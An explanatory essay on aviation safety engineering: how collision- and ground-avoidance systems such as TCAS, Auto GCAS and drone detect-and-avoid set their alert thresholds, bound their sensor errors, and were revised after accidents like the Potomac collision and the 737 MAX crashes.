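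| Event | Proposed maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuisance activation, flying continuously at the minimum clearance over mountainous terrain | 1 in 10 |
| The system fails to perform its function | 1 in 1,000 |
| A mistaken activation creates a risk of collision, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
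| A mistaken activation creates a risk of collision, en route | 1 in 100,000 |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 for failing to perform makes sense as the chance that the system is out of order, but not as a rate of crashes. The FAA guidance that LeClair and colleagues quote puts fatal accidents in restricted visibility, for small single-engine aeroplanes, at about 1 in 10,000 flight hours, so one crash in 1,000 hours would be ten times worse than the record without the system. LeClair and colleagues also use 1 in 1,000 for the share of dangerous situations in which the escape fails, which is a different quantity and needs different evidence.

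Their case for tolerating any failed escapes rests on the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall. The collisions that remain with the system include those it wasn't designed to prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. Say a fleet would have 50 collisions with the ground without the system. With it, the fleet has 5 that it wasn't designed to prevent, 4 from failed escapes and 1 that the system caused, so the ratio is (5 + 4 + 1) ÷ 50 = 0.2. If an error in the terrain database raised the number of collisions caused by the system from 1 to 41, the ratio would be 1, and the system would provide no net safety benefit.

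### The judgements inside the calculation

The ratio counts every collision equally, but people may not want to. In the example with the database error, the system would save 41 flights that were about to crash and destroy 41 that were in no danger. LeClair and colleagues treat causing a collision as completely different from failing to prevent one, and they allow a lower probability of causing one. That seems right, but it is an ethical judgement that the ratio doesn't include.

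The targets also depend on what people are prepared to accept. The guidance permits a hazardous failure 100 times as often on the smallest aeroplanes as on the largest class covered by the same rules. People also have to judge how severe a failure is. LeClair and colleagues place a mistaken command from the ground-avoidance system somewhere between major and hazardous, depending on the situation, and for a small aeroplane that choice changes the permitted failure rate tenfold. To show how well the system must perform, they use a US Air Force test convention in which "high risk" means more than 1 chance in 1,000 of hitting the ground. They concede that the probabilities assigned to these risk bands are "by no means validated statistically".

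Estimating the risk takes judgement too. Collisions are too rare to count in flight tests, so engineers simulate large numbers of encounters drawn from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes models built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. For new kinds of aircraft there may be too little data, and modellers then have to rely on expert knowledge, which raises the problem of the four officers again.

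The assumptions in a model can change its results a great deal. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a conflicting instruction from air traffic control. For drones, ASSURE's *Conduct Safety Risk Management Analysis on sUAS DAA Systems* lists visibility, sensor capability and the timing of detection among the strongest influences on the results of simulated encounters. An analyst who simulated less haze could therefore make the same drone look safer.

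Even so, working back from harm is the better method where the data exist, because critics can challenge each judgement separately. If they doubt the encounter model, they can collect more radar tracks, but if they are given only a figure of 800 metres, they can do little except ask someone else's opinion. The developers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, had to decide how many needless alerts they would accept for a reduction in collision risk. Katz and colleagues describe techniques for inferring the balance that regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations want, and a tuning process that took 15 months. The surveillance drone's designers would find it harder to work back from harm, because there is no comparable nine-month set of radar tracks showing hostile aircraft approaching unarmed drones.

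### Clearing an aircraft and trusting a pilot

Someone still has to accept the risk that remains, and the Navy does this differently for aircraft and for pilots. To clear an aircraft, specialists at Naval Air Systems Command review the evidence in their own fields, which ranges from expert opinion to detailed engineering analysis. Certification officials combine the reviews and decide whether to accept the risk. Their clearance means that the aircraft can do its mission safely when flown by a qualified pilot, so they assume the pilot's judgement is sound.

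A helicopter pilot earns that qualification during a squadron posting of about three years. The pilot first qualifies as a second pilot, then completes a syllabus and the required flying hours, and passes an oral examination. The commanding officer must also trust the pilot to cope when things go wrong. The officer doesn't have to put a number on that trust or list the situations it covers. That trust can be misplaced. Costello and Xu mention several fatal accidents over 15 years in which naval pilots' decisions led to failed landings at unprepared sites.

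An autonomous drone must be approved both as an aircraft and as a pilot, because it makes the pilot's decisions. A commander could watch one fly for three years, but a good record would be weaker evidence than a pilot's if the drone had met only situations its programmers expected. The Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, avoids this problem because an operator remains responsible for it and, if the radio link fails, it lands at a point chosen before the flight without assessing the site.

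## How much distance or time does a safe escape need?

The designer of a real aircraft would have to justify its decision ranges, which Costello and Xu could choose freely for their simulated drone. Each range depends on how fast the danger approaches and how long the aircraft needs to avoid it.

### Adding up the distance

The gap between two aircraft shrinks at the closing speed, V. It keeps shrinking while one of them detects the danger, decides what to do and carries out the manoeuvre. Some separation, S, must remain at the end. The other aircraft may also be nearer than the fused track puts it, so the calculation needs an allowance, E, for position error. The decision range is then

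D = V × (time to detect + time to decide + time to manoeuvre) + S + E

Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 250 knots each close at 500 knots, or 257 metres a second. If detection takes 5 seconds, the decision 5 and the manoeuvre 15, the gap shrinks by about 6.4 kilometres in those 25 seconds. Adding a kilometre of separation and an allowance for an 800-metre error brings the decision range to about 8.2 kilometres, or 32 seconds of flight.

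At this speed, a second of hesitation uses up as much distance as 257 metres of position error. The fixed distances matter more in a slow overtake. An aircraft overtaking another at a closing speed of 50 knots closes only about 640 metres in 25 seconds, so the same separation and error allowance make up nearly three quarters of the decision range.

The formula also needs the closing speed, which software estimates from successive positions and can get wrong. If it estimates 450 knots when the true speed is 500, it will place the 25-second point at 5.8 kilometres instead of 6.4, and the aircraft will start its escape with 22.5 seconds left. Costello and Xu's error distance misses this kind of error, because a track can show the threat in the right place but at the wrong speed.

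For the paper's drone, S is probably the most important term, since a hostile aircraft can do harm from a distance. At 300 knots, the hostile aircraft would cover the 10-nautical-mile escape range in two minutes. If it carried a weapon with a range of 6 nautical miles (an invented figure), the drone would be within reach after 48 seconds. Turning away would give the drone more time by lowering the closing speed, but the gap would grow only if the drone were faster than its pursuer.

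### How TCAS sets its limits in seconds

Since the distance depends so much on speed, TCAS on airliners mostly uses time instead. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's range, altitude and closing speed. It then divides range by closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau. At a closing speed of 500 knots and a range of 3.47 nautical miles, tau is 25 seconds. A similar calculation gives the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. TCAS normally issues an alert only when both times are short enough.

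TCAS II issues a traffic advisory to tell the crew to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory to tell them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The thresholds below come from a guide to version 7.1 of the system on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Range that triggers a resolution advisory at low closing speeds | Vertical separation sought |
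|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nautical miles | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 nautical miles | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 nautical miles | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 nautical miles | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nautical miles | 600 ft |
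| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nautical miles | 700 ft |

The fourth column covers slow overtakes. At a closing speed of 20 knots, an aircraft 25 seconds away is about 260 metres away, which is far too close for a first warning. TCAS therefore adds a minimum distance. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it issues the resolution advisory at about a kilometre, however slowly the aircraft are closing.

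The 25 seconds leave little room for a slow response. The designers assumed that a pilot begins to respond within five seconds, accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and then holds a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. Starting from level flight, the aircraft would climb about 460 feet by the time of closest approach, and the separation TCAS is designed to achieve at that altitude is 350 feet. If the pilot takes ten seconds to begin, the aircraft climbs only about 335 feet. A little over four seconds of extra delay therefore uses up the margin, unless the other aircraft moves away too.

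TCAS also needs reliable surveillance out to 14 nautical miles, and it is meant to handle closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots. At that speed, a 35-second resolution advisory needs 11.7 nautical miles, which is within the required range, but a 48-second traffic advisory would need 16. Direction matters much less, because neither of the two time tests uses it. TCAS can issue both advisories without a reliable bearing, and uses bearing mainly to draw the traffic display and to filter out aircraft that will pass well to one side. The drone's error limit, by contrast, applies equally to errors in range and direction.

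Longer thresholds would produce more nuisance alerts. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024), written for the FAA, defines a nuisance advisory as one that TCAS issues according to its specifications when there was no risk of collision, and notes that such alerts are unnecessary "only in hindsight". Many occur when one aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet above or below another. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards a level one is 25 seconds from the other's altitude when it is 1,250 feet below, 250 feet before the climb was due to end. TCAS projects the climb in a straight line and has no access to the altitude at which the pilot intends to stop. Later versions have extra logic that reduces these alerts, but Suchy still lists them as a weakness.

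### "Well clear" for drones

Pilots are supposed to look out for other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them long before TCAS would intervene. The US right-of-way rules don't define this distance, so pilots judge it themselves. A drone has no pilot on board to make that judgement, so its designers need a numerical definition of "well clear".

For larger drones, the standards body RTCA defined "well clear" in its 2017 standard DO-365. A drone is no longer well clear when the other aircraft is within 450 feet vertically, is on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and is less than 35 seconds away by a measure much like the one TCAS uses. Two aircraft closing at 500 knots cover 9 kilometres in 35 seconds. Below 20,000 feet, the drone reaches this boundary before TCAS would issue a resolution advisory, so it can move away with a gentler manoeuvre before the situation becomes an emergency.

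A remote pilot needs an even earlier alert to stay outside that boundary. In NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023), which tested a collision avoidance system for helicopters, the first alerts were cautions that came about 90 seconds ahead and suggested a manoeuvre rather than commanding one. Ninety seconds at 500 knots is 23 kilometres, which is a long range for a sensor to detect a small aircraft without a transponder.

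Time margins this long are hard to keep near an airport, where aircraft routinely circle close together. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports flight tests with the FAA in which the company Reliable collected data on this problem for future standards. Its system alerts a remote pilot to traffic with and without transponders and recommends a manoeuvre. The company says such data would be "nearly impossible to generate in a lab environment". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because pilots don't all fly the same pattern.

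### Why alerts stop near the ground

TCAS drops its advisories in stages as an aircraft descends. Below 1,450 feet above the ground it stops issuing advisories to descend faster, and below 1,100 feet it stops issuing advisories to descend at all. Below about 1,000 feet it issues no resolution advisories. The first two cut-offs exist because the ground is too close. The third is a compromise that designers made to limit nuisance alerts, according to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

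That accident happened on the evening of 29 January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. About two minutes before the collision, when the aircraft were some 6.5 nautical miles apart, a controller told the helicopter crew about the jet (NTSB, 2026). Because of poor radio reception, the crew didn't receive the word "circling", which described how the jet would reach its runway.

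The jet's crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, which matches the threshold in the first row of the table. At the average closing speed over those last two minutes, about 195 knots, the helicopter would have been 2 kilometres away. No resolution advisory followed because the jet was too low. The NTSB (2026) explains that under FAA guidance, which the airline had adopted, crews were to look for the traffic and were prohibited from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. So although TCAS had worked as designed, the crew could act on its warning only if they found the helicopter in the dark within 20 seconds.

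The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting, and its crew believed they had the jet in sight, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. They were also higher than they thought. According to ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), errors within the permitted tolerances of the helicopter's altimeter system probably made it read about 100 feet too low, so the crew believed they were below the maximum altitude for their route. This error is the E in the formula, applied to the aircraft's own altitude. It equals a third of the vertical separation that TCAS is designed to achieve at the lowest altitudes where it gives instructions.

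In investigators' simulations, the traffic advisory would have come eight seconds earlier if the jet had carried the newer ACAS X system. Also lowering the cut-off for resolution advisories to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. Giving the helicopter its own version of the system reduced the risk by more than half without any change to the jet's cut-off.

These results make a strong case against the present cut-off, at least for newer equipment, but they measure only the benefit of changing it. Some crews would have to break off a landing for an aircraft that was never going to hit them, and a regulator would need to know how often that would happen at busy airports before settling on 300 feet. The original designers may have been right to worry about nuisance alerts, but the Washington collision shows that avoiding them can lead to great harm.

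### Waiting until a pilot would have reacted

A system that protects against hitting terrain can wait much longer than TCAS before acting, because terrain doesn't turn or climb. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters waits until the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, then flies the recovery itself.

The system has to fly the aircraft itself because an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Hard turns can drain the blood from a pilot's head and cause a blackout, and Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) cite research giving a total incapacitation time of 28 seconds. A conscious pilot may not respond either. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground warnings or turned the systems off because so many warnings were false.

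The software starts by predicting a recovery path, which is where the aircraft would go if it began to pull up now. The present course alone doesn't show whether the aircraft is in danger, because a jet can dive toward a mountain safely if it still has room to pull out. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* that the F-16 version considers one recovery, a climb with the wings level. NASA's version for light aircraft considers three: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn.

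Next, the software compares each path with a stored terrain map, to which it adds a buffer of empty space, and rules out any path that enters the buffer. It takes control only when the last clear path is about to be ruled out, and then flies that path. This gives the pilot as long as possible to act first. The recovery begins with a firm pull-up, trades speed for height and then settles into a steady climb. The software returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

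How late the system can leave it depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. In a simple calculation, an aircraft at speed v in a dive of angle γ that pulls n times the force of gravity loses a height of roughly

h = v² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ [g × (n − 1)]

before it levels out, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots in a 30-degree dive, a fighter pulling 5 g loses about 145 metres. At 2 g the same aircraft would lose about 580 metres and would have to start far earlier. Certified autopilots on civil aircraft generally command less than 2 g, as LeClair and colleagues note, although their early flight tests suggest that a choice of escape paths makes up for some of this.

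### Where the 1.5 seconds come from

The best-known limit for Auto GCAS is 1.5 seconds. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who helped develop the system, told Aviation Today that extensive testing had found this to be the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash. If the pilot hasn't reacted by then, the system can treat the situation as an emergency. The limit is based on what pilots can do, not on how accurate the sensors are.

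LeClair and colleagues describe how US Air Force testers use the same figure within a wider set of conventions. The testers treat a dive as routine if it leaves more than 8 seconds to recognise an error, as medium risk below 4 seconds, and as high risk below 2.5. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system. These margins are for trained crews who know exactly what test they are flying. For a disoriented private pilot, LeClair and colleagues think it acceptable for the system to intervene with 4 to 10 seconds left, though they base this on limited flight tests.

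Auto GCAS has saved eleven F-16 pilots, according to the latest count that Hook and colleagues give, which comes from a 2021 source. An earlier count in Aviation Today was eight pilots and seven aircraft. These counts are good evidence that the system works, because a pilot with so little time left and no sign of a reaction was very probably going to crash. They don't measure how often the system failed, or how often it took over from pilots who had the situation under control.

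### What a late escape demands of the sensors

Waiting until the last moment keeps Auto GCAS from interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose, but it leaves little room for error. In the 30-degree dive at 400 knots, the fighter loses about 103 metres of height a second, or about 154 metres in 1.5 seconds. If an error in the terrain map or the aircraft's own altitude makes the fighter seem 100 metres higher above the ground than it is, nearly two thirds of that margin is gone before the pull-up starts. In the head-on encounter at 500 knots, a 100-metre error in range takes up 0.4 of the 25 seconds, or less than 2 per cent.

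Using a longer time doesn't solve the problem for a slower aircraft. At 2,000 feet a minute, a brisk descent for a light aircraft, it loses only about 41 metres of height in 4 seconds. A designer who doesn't trust the map to within 41 metres has to add a larger buffer or make the system act earlier, either of which will cause more needless recoveries. How long the system can safely wait therefore depends on how accurate the map is.

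The recovery path must also be predicted accurately, because an error there can make an aircraft hit a hill it was expected to clear, even when its position and the hill's shape are known exactly. Hook and colleagues compared NASA's predictions with the flight of a simulated Cessna 172 and found them very good in most conditions, but less so in left turns. Left turns were also the least successful simulated recoveries, avoiding the ground 96.6 per cent of the time, against 98.8 per cent for right turns.

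Auto GCAS must detect when its data are too poor to use. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system switches off if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. LeClair and colleagues likewise want a civil version to go into standby when position, altitude or airspeed data become too poor. Disengaging prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot unprotected when the instruments are least reliable.

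### A third of flights in the civil tests

Light aircraft have the most to gain from ground collision avoidance. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that it could prevent up to 26 per cent of fatal accidents in US general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, and save about 110 lives a year if every such aircraft had it. The FAA sponsored their tests of how one version of NASA's software would fit in with ordinary flying.

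The researchers used recorded ADS-B reports instead of test flights. Cessna 172s had broadcast the reports around Van Nuys, California, from January to April 2021. The researchers estimated data missing from the broadcasts, such as bank angle, and ran the software on 8,241 flights to see when it would have taken over. It would have taken over at least once on 34 per cent of the flights, and 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour.

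The 34 per cent is the share of flights with any activation, although Hook and colleagues describe it as the share with unrequired activations. Some activations were warranted, as when a pilot practised emergency landings away from a runway. Others came from faulty data, such as recorded altitudes that suddenly dropped almost to zero. The researchers also had no wind data. The true share of flights with a nuisance activation is therefore probably somewhat lower, but it would have to be many times lower before many pilots would leave the system switched on.

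Most of the activations happened near runways, where landing aircraft deliberately descend to the ground, which the software is designed to prevent. NASA had already set the software to ignore threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. In the March flights this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, and many of the rest came just outside the rectangle, often as pilots practised touch-and-go landings. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of a runway instead. This would help, but it has the same trade-off as the TCAS cut-off, because it would also suppress the activation for an aircraft about to hit a hill within that distance on its approach.

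LeClair and colleagues got better results from a different version of the software, which produced few nuisance activations in 53 flights that included low flying and landings. But those flights totalled only 61.3 hours. Even with no nuisance activations, that would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 20 hours. Their target for cruising flight is 1 in 1,000 hours.

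The software that intervened so often also avoided the ground in 98.45 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures happened close to stalling speed in steep mountains, where a light aircraft has little ability to climb away. The failure rate of about 1 in 65 is much higher than the 1 in 1,000 that LeClair and colleagues propose, but the simulated emergencies were random combinations of conditions and probably harsher than a typical accident.

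In most of the simulated recoveries the aircraft cleared the terrain by a comfortable distance, which suggests that the software acted earlier than it had to. A later trigger would spare pilots some needless recoveries but reduce that clearance. The tests covered only one tuning, so they can't show how much of the 98.45 per cent would remain with a later trigger. Repeating them with several buffer sizes would measure this trade-off directly.

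### Can the pilot overrule it?

LeClair and colleagues propose a civil design in which the pilot can disconnect the system at any time and fly by hand. The pilot gets a visual alert just before the system takes over and a spoken warning when it does. If the pilot disconnects while the terrain is still a threat, the visual warning stays on. The designers have to allow for pilots failing to stop an unnecessary recovery as well as stopping one that is saving the aircraft.

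An override is a good safeguard on a clear day, when the pilot can see that there is no hill. In cloud, the pilot has to cross-check other instruments to find out whether the recovery is a mistake, and LeClair and colleagues expect this to reduce safety margins in most cases. The pilot would be checking while the aircraft climbed or turned unexpectedly, perhaps with only a few seconds to decide. An unconscious pilot can't use the override.

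Boeing objects to automatic recovery on more general grounds. It told Aviation Today that its philosophy is for pilots to stay in full control during pull-ups and traffic avoidance, and that it had found no economic or safety benefit in the function. Airbus had studied such a system but wasn't actively pursuing it. Airline crews have at least two pilots, who seldom black out in a turn, so there is less reason to take control from them than from a fighter pilot. But keeping pilots in control assumes that they know the aircraft's situation better than the machine does, which may not be true. The Black Hawk crew near Washington, for example, trusted an altimeter that was probably off by 100 feet.

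## How can an aircraft tell that its own readings are wrong?

A limit on error is useful in flight only if the aircraft can detect when its error exceeds the limit. It can't measure the error directly because it doesn't know its true position. Engineers can instead calculate how large the error might plausibly be, or compare the reading with another that should agree with it. Satellite navigation relies mainly on calculation, and the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX relies mainly on comparison.

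### How satellite navigation bounds its error

A satellite receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the satellite's signal. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for three position coordinates and the error in its own clock. Further errors come from the satellites' clocks and orbits, varying signal delays in the upper atmosphere, and reflections off buildings and the ground.

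Europe runs a service called EGNOS to support landing approaches, and North America has a similar one called WAAS. Ground stations at known positions receive the same satellite signals as the aircraft, so each service can measure the errors, exclude faulty satellites and broadcast corrections. It also broadcasts bounds on the errors that remain.

The receiver uses these bounds to calculate two protection levels. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle around the true position, within which the reported position should lie. The vertical protection level is the equivalent bound for height. The receiver compares each protection level with its alert limit, the largest error allowed for the operation. If either level exceeds its limit, the guidance is unusable for that operation.

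LPV-200, one of the most demanding approaches of this kind, brings an aircraft down to a decision height of 200 feet. Its alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically, and the FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 90* gives the same limits for WAAS. In no more than 1 approach in 5 million may the error exceed a limit without a warning within six seconds, a period called the time to alert. In six seconds, an aircraft on a normal three-degree path at 140 knots flies about 430 metres and descends about 23 metres, more than a third of the decision height.

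The limits are much looser over remote oceans, where the horizontal limit is 7.4 kilometres and the warning may take up to five minutes. A receiver with a protection level of 100 metres is therefore good enough to cross the Atlantic but not to land in cloud.

### The same approach on three days

The receiver treats the remaining error as normally distributed. On a normal curve, only about 1 error in 10 million is more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero, so in simplified form

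vertical protection level = 5.33 × σ

In an invented example, an aircraft flies the same LPV-200 approach on three days, and its horizontal protection level is always well within the limit. On Monday, σ for the vertical error is 5 metres, so the vertical protection level is about 27 metres. The approach can go ahead because this is below the 35-metre limit.

On Tuesday, a solar storm disturbs the upper atmosphere and σ rises to 7 metres. The protection level is now about 37 metres, so the receiver withdraws the vertical guidance. The true error may be only 3 metres, as it was on Monday, but nobody on board can know that. The FAA's manual for pilots says that if the receiver flags only the vertical guidance, the pilot may be able to continue with horizontal guidance alone, which means stopping the descent at a greater height. A protection level of 37 metres would still be low enough for a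 less demanding type of approach, whose vertical limit is 50 metres.

On Wednesday, the service fails to detect a fault in its own corrections. The receiver still calculates a protection level of 27 metres, so the approach passes the test, but the guidance is 45 metres too low. Where the aircraft should be 61 metres (200 feet) up, it is 16 metres up. A pressure altimeter, which doesn't use satellites, would show the aircraft reaching 200 feet too early, but the receiver's test doesn't include the altimeter. *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, published by Inside GNSS, calls any error larger than its protection level an "out of tolerance condition". This condition isn't always dangerous, since an error of 30 metres on Wednesday would have exceeded the protection level but not the alert limit.

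Tuesday's case happens in practice. In October 2023, solar and geomagnetic activity made EGNOS unavailable for some approaches in southern Europe on the 11th, and in both southern and northern Europe on the 21st. The European Union reports that its monitoring in that period found no error that exceeded an alert limit without a timely warning. This is encouraging because the protection levels grew as conditions got worse. The 2021 drone inequalities would not adjust this way if nobody updated their σ.

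To confirm the figure of 1 in 5 million from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, an operator would need about 15 million approaches without a single failure. The figure therefore has to rest on an analysis of what could go wrong, and that analysis has limits. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, defines the requirements for a "fault-free" receiver, so they don't cover faults in the equipment on board. A separate approval process deals with those.

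EGNOS also loses its guidance more often than ICAO's standard allows. In the core of its service area, the specified chance of an interruption in any 15 seconds is less than 1 in 10,000, compared with the standard's 8 in a million. Over a 150-second approach, that comes to about 1 interruption in 1,000 approaches instead of 1 in 12,500. ICAO lets authorities publish approaches anyway if they take precautions, but it doesn't relax the limit on undetected errors. Being stricter about undetected errors than about interruptions seems right as long as an interrupted aircraft has somewhere else to go.

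### What agreement between sensors proves

If an aircraft has two sensors for the same angle, and one reads 4 degrees while the other reads 22, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. The software can switch off whatever depends on the angle, or alert a pilot, who may have other evidence.

If an aircraft has three sensors measuring the same quantity, its software can use the middle reading. If one sensor fails, the middle reading will still be within the range of the two good ones. Satellite navigation receivers can do a similar check when extra satellites are in view. With five, a receiver can detect that its measurements are inconsistent, and with six it can usually work out which satellite to exclude.

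Agreement between sensors rules out only errors that they don't share. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 flight hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1 failure in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a maintenance mistake, they fail together about once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often. A third sensor of the same type would help little, because the shared cause would probably affect it too. It could even make things worse, because if ice held two of the three sensors at the same wrong angle, they would outvote the one that worked.

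### One false angle on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's original flight-control software could push the nose down without comparing the readings from the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. These sensors are vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage that measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and further forward. Near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing addressed this with a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle of attack was high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

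The original MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from one vane. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) reports that if that vane kept giving a falsely high reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. It did this at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command lasted about nine seconds. The pilots could counter it with electric switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches, even after a brief touch, reset MCAS, and five seconds later it trimmed the nose down again.

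Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so the commands could add up. If the pilots removed only 1.5 (an invented figure) of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three rounds. If the error grew large enough, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On each flight, false data from a single vane had activated MCAS.

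The Lion Air vane was a replacement that a workshop had miscalibrated, and nobody noticed. The unit on the aircraft that processes the vanes' signals can detect an electrical fault, such as a short circuit, and it then stops labelling the data as valid. But a miscalibrated sensor, or a vane bent by a bird, may have no electrical fault, so the unit still labels its wrong readings as valid. The FAA calls these readings "valid erroneous" data.

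Comparing the reading with the other vane's could have exposed the error. The aircraft had a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two vanes, but it worked only if the airline had also chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020) state that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA, airlines or pilots.

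That left the crew as the last check. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and flown on to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem and deal with it using existing procedures. One crew's success was weak evidence for this, especially as the bad vane also caused several other misleading effects in the cockpit. The second crash happened just over four months after the first.

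### Changes that improve awareness

In the redesign, the flight control computers compare the readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing derived the 5.5 degrees from the sensors' tolerances and from normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. Raising the limit would make it less likely that MCAS is disabled needlessly, but would let larger errors go undetected.

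Comparing the two vanes can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS because the software can safely switch it off. Pilots can fly the aircraft without it, and tests by Boeing and the FAA found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without it. A drone landing itself in cloud would need more than two sensors to measure its height if it had no other source for that measurement, because it couldn't safely do without it.

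When the vanes differ by less than 5.5 degrees, the software takes the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result. This works well against a reading that flickers. If one vane holds steady at 3 degrees while the other jumps between 1 and 5, the result stays at 3. But the previous result isn't a reading from a third sensor, so this method can't reliably remove a steady error. If one vane always reads 5 degrees too high, the result is correct as the true angle climbs to 10 degrees. When the true angle drops back to 6, the vanes read 6 and 11 and the previous result is 10, so the result stays at 10, which is 4 degrees too high.

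Boeing also made the two computers check each other's stabiliser commands. Each calculates what the command should be and takes over if the other's commands differ for a total of one second. The standby computer uses the same data as the active one, so it can catch a fault in the active computer's processing but not a false angle reading, which would affect both equally.

The disagreement alert now works on every 737 MAX. It appears when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, a looser test than the one for MCAS. At a difference of 7 degrees, for example, pilots see a light indicating that the trim function has failed but no message that the vanes disagree. Before the fleet returned to service, operators also had to test both vanes on each aircraft using a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle. Workshops now make an independent final check for calibration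 errors after a repair. Of the measures listed, only these two checks compare a vane with the true angle.

### Changes that limit the harm

Other parts of the redesign limit how MCAS responds if a false reading still gets through. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can't act again until the angle has dropped well below the threshold. The pilots' trim switches pause it but no longer reset it, so the total nose-down command stays within a single allowance of at most 2.5 degrees, however often they use the switches. The angle must also go from low to high after the flaps are up, so a vane stuck high since take-off shouldn't trigger MCAS at all.

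The software also limits how far repeated MCAS activations can move the stabiliser. It records the stabiliser's position when MCAS first acts. If the stabiliser moves too far from there, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight, early enough that the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to be triggered, given the other changes, but it required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carries out a procedure.

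These limits matter most when the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one vane, because MCAS keeps running on the other and is back to a single sensor with nothing to compare it against. The FAA accepts this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because the result would be one command of up to 2.5 degrees. The first reason holds only if the vanes fail independently, but the limit on the command applies even if they share a fault.

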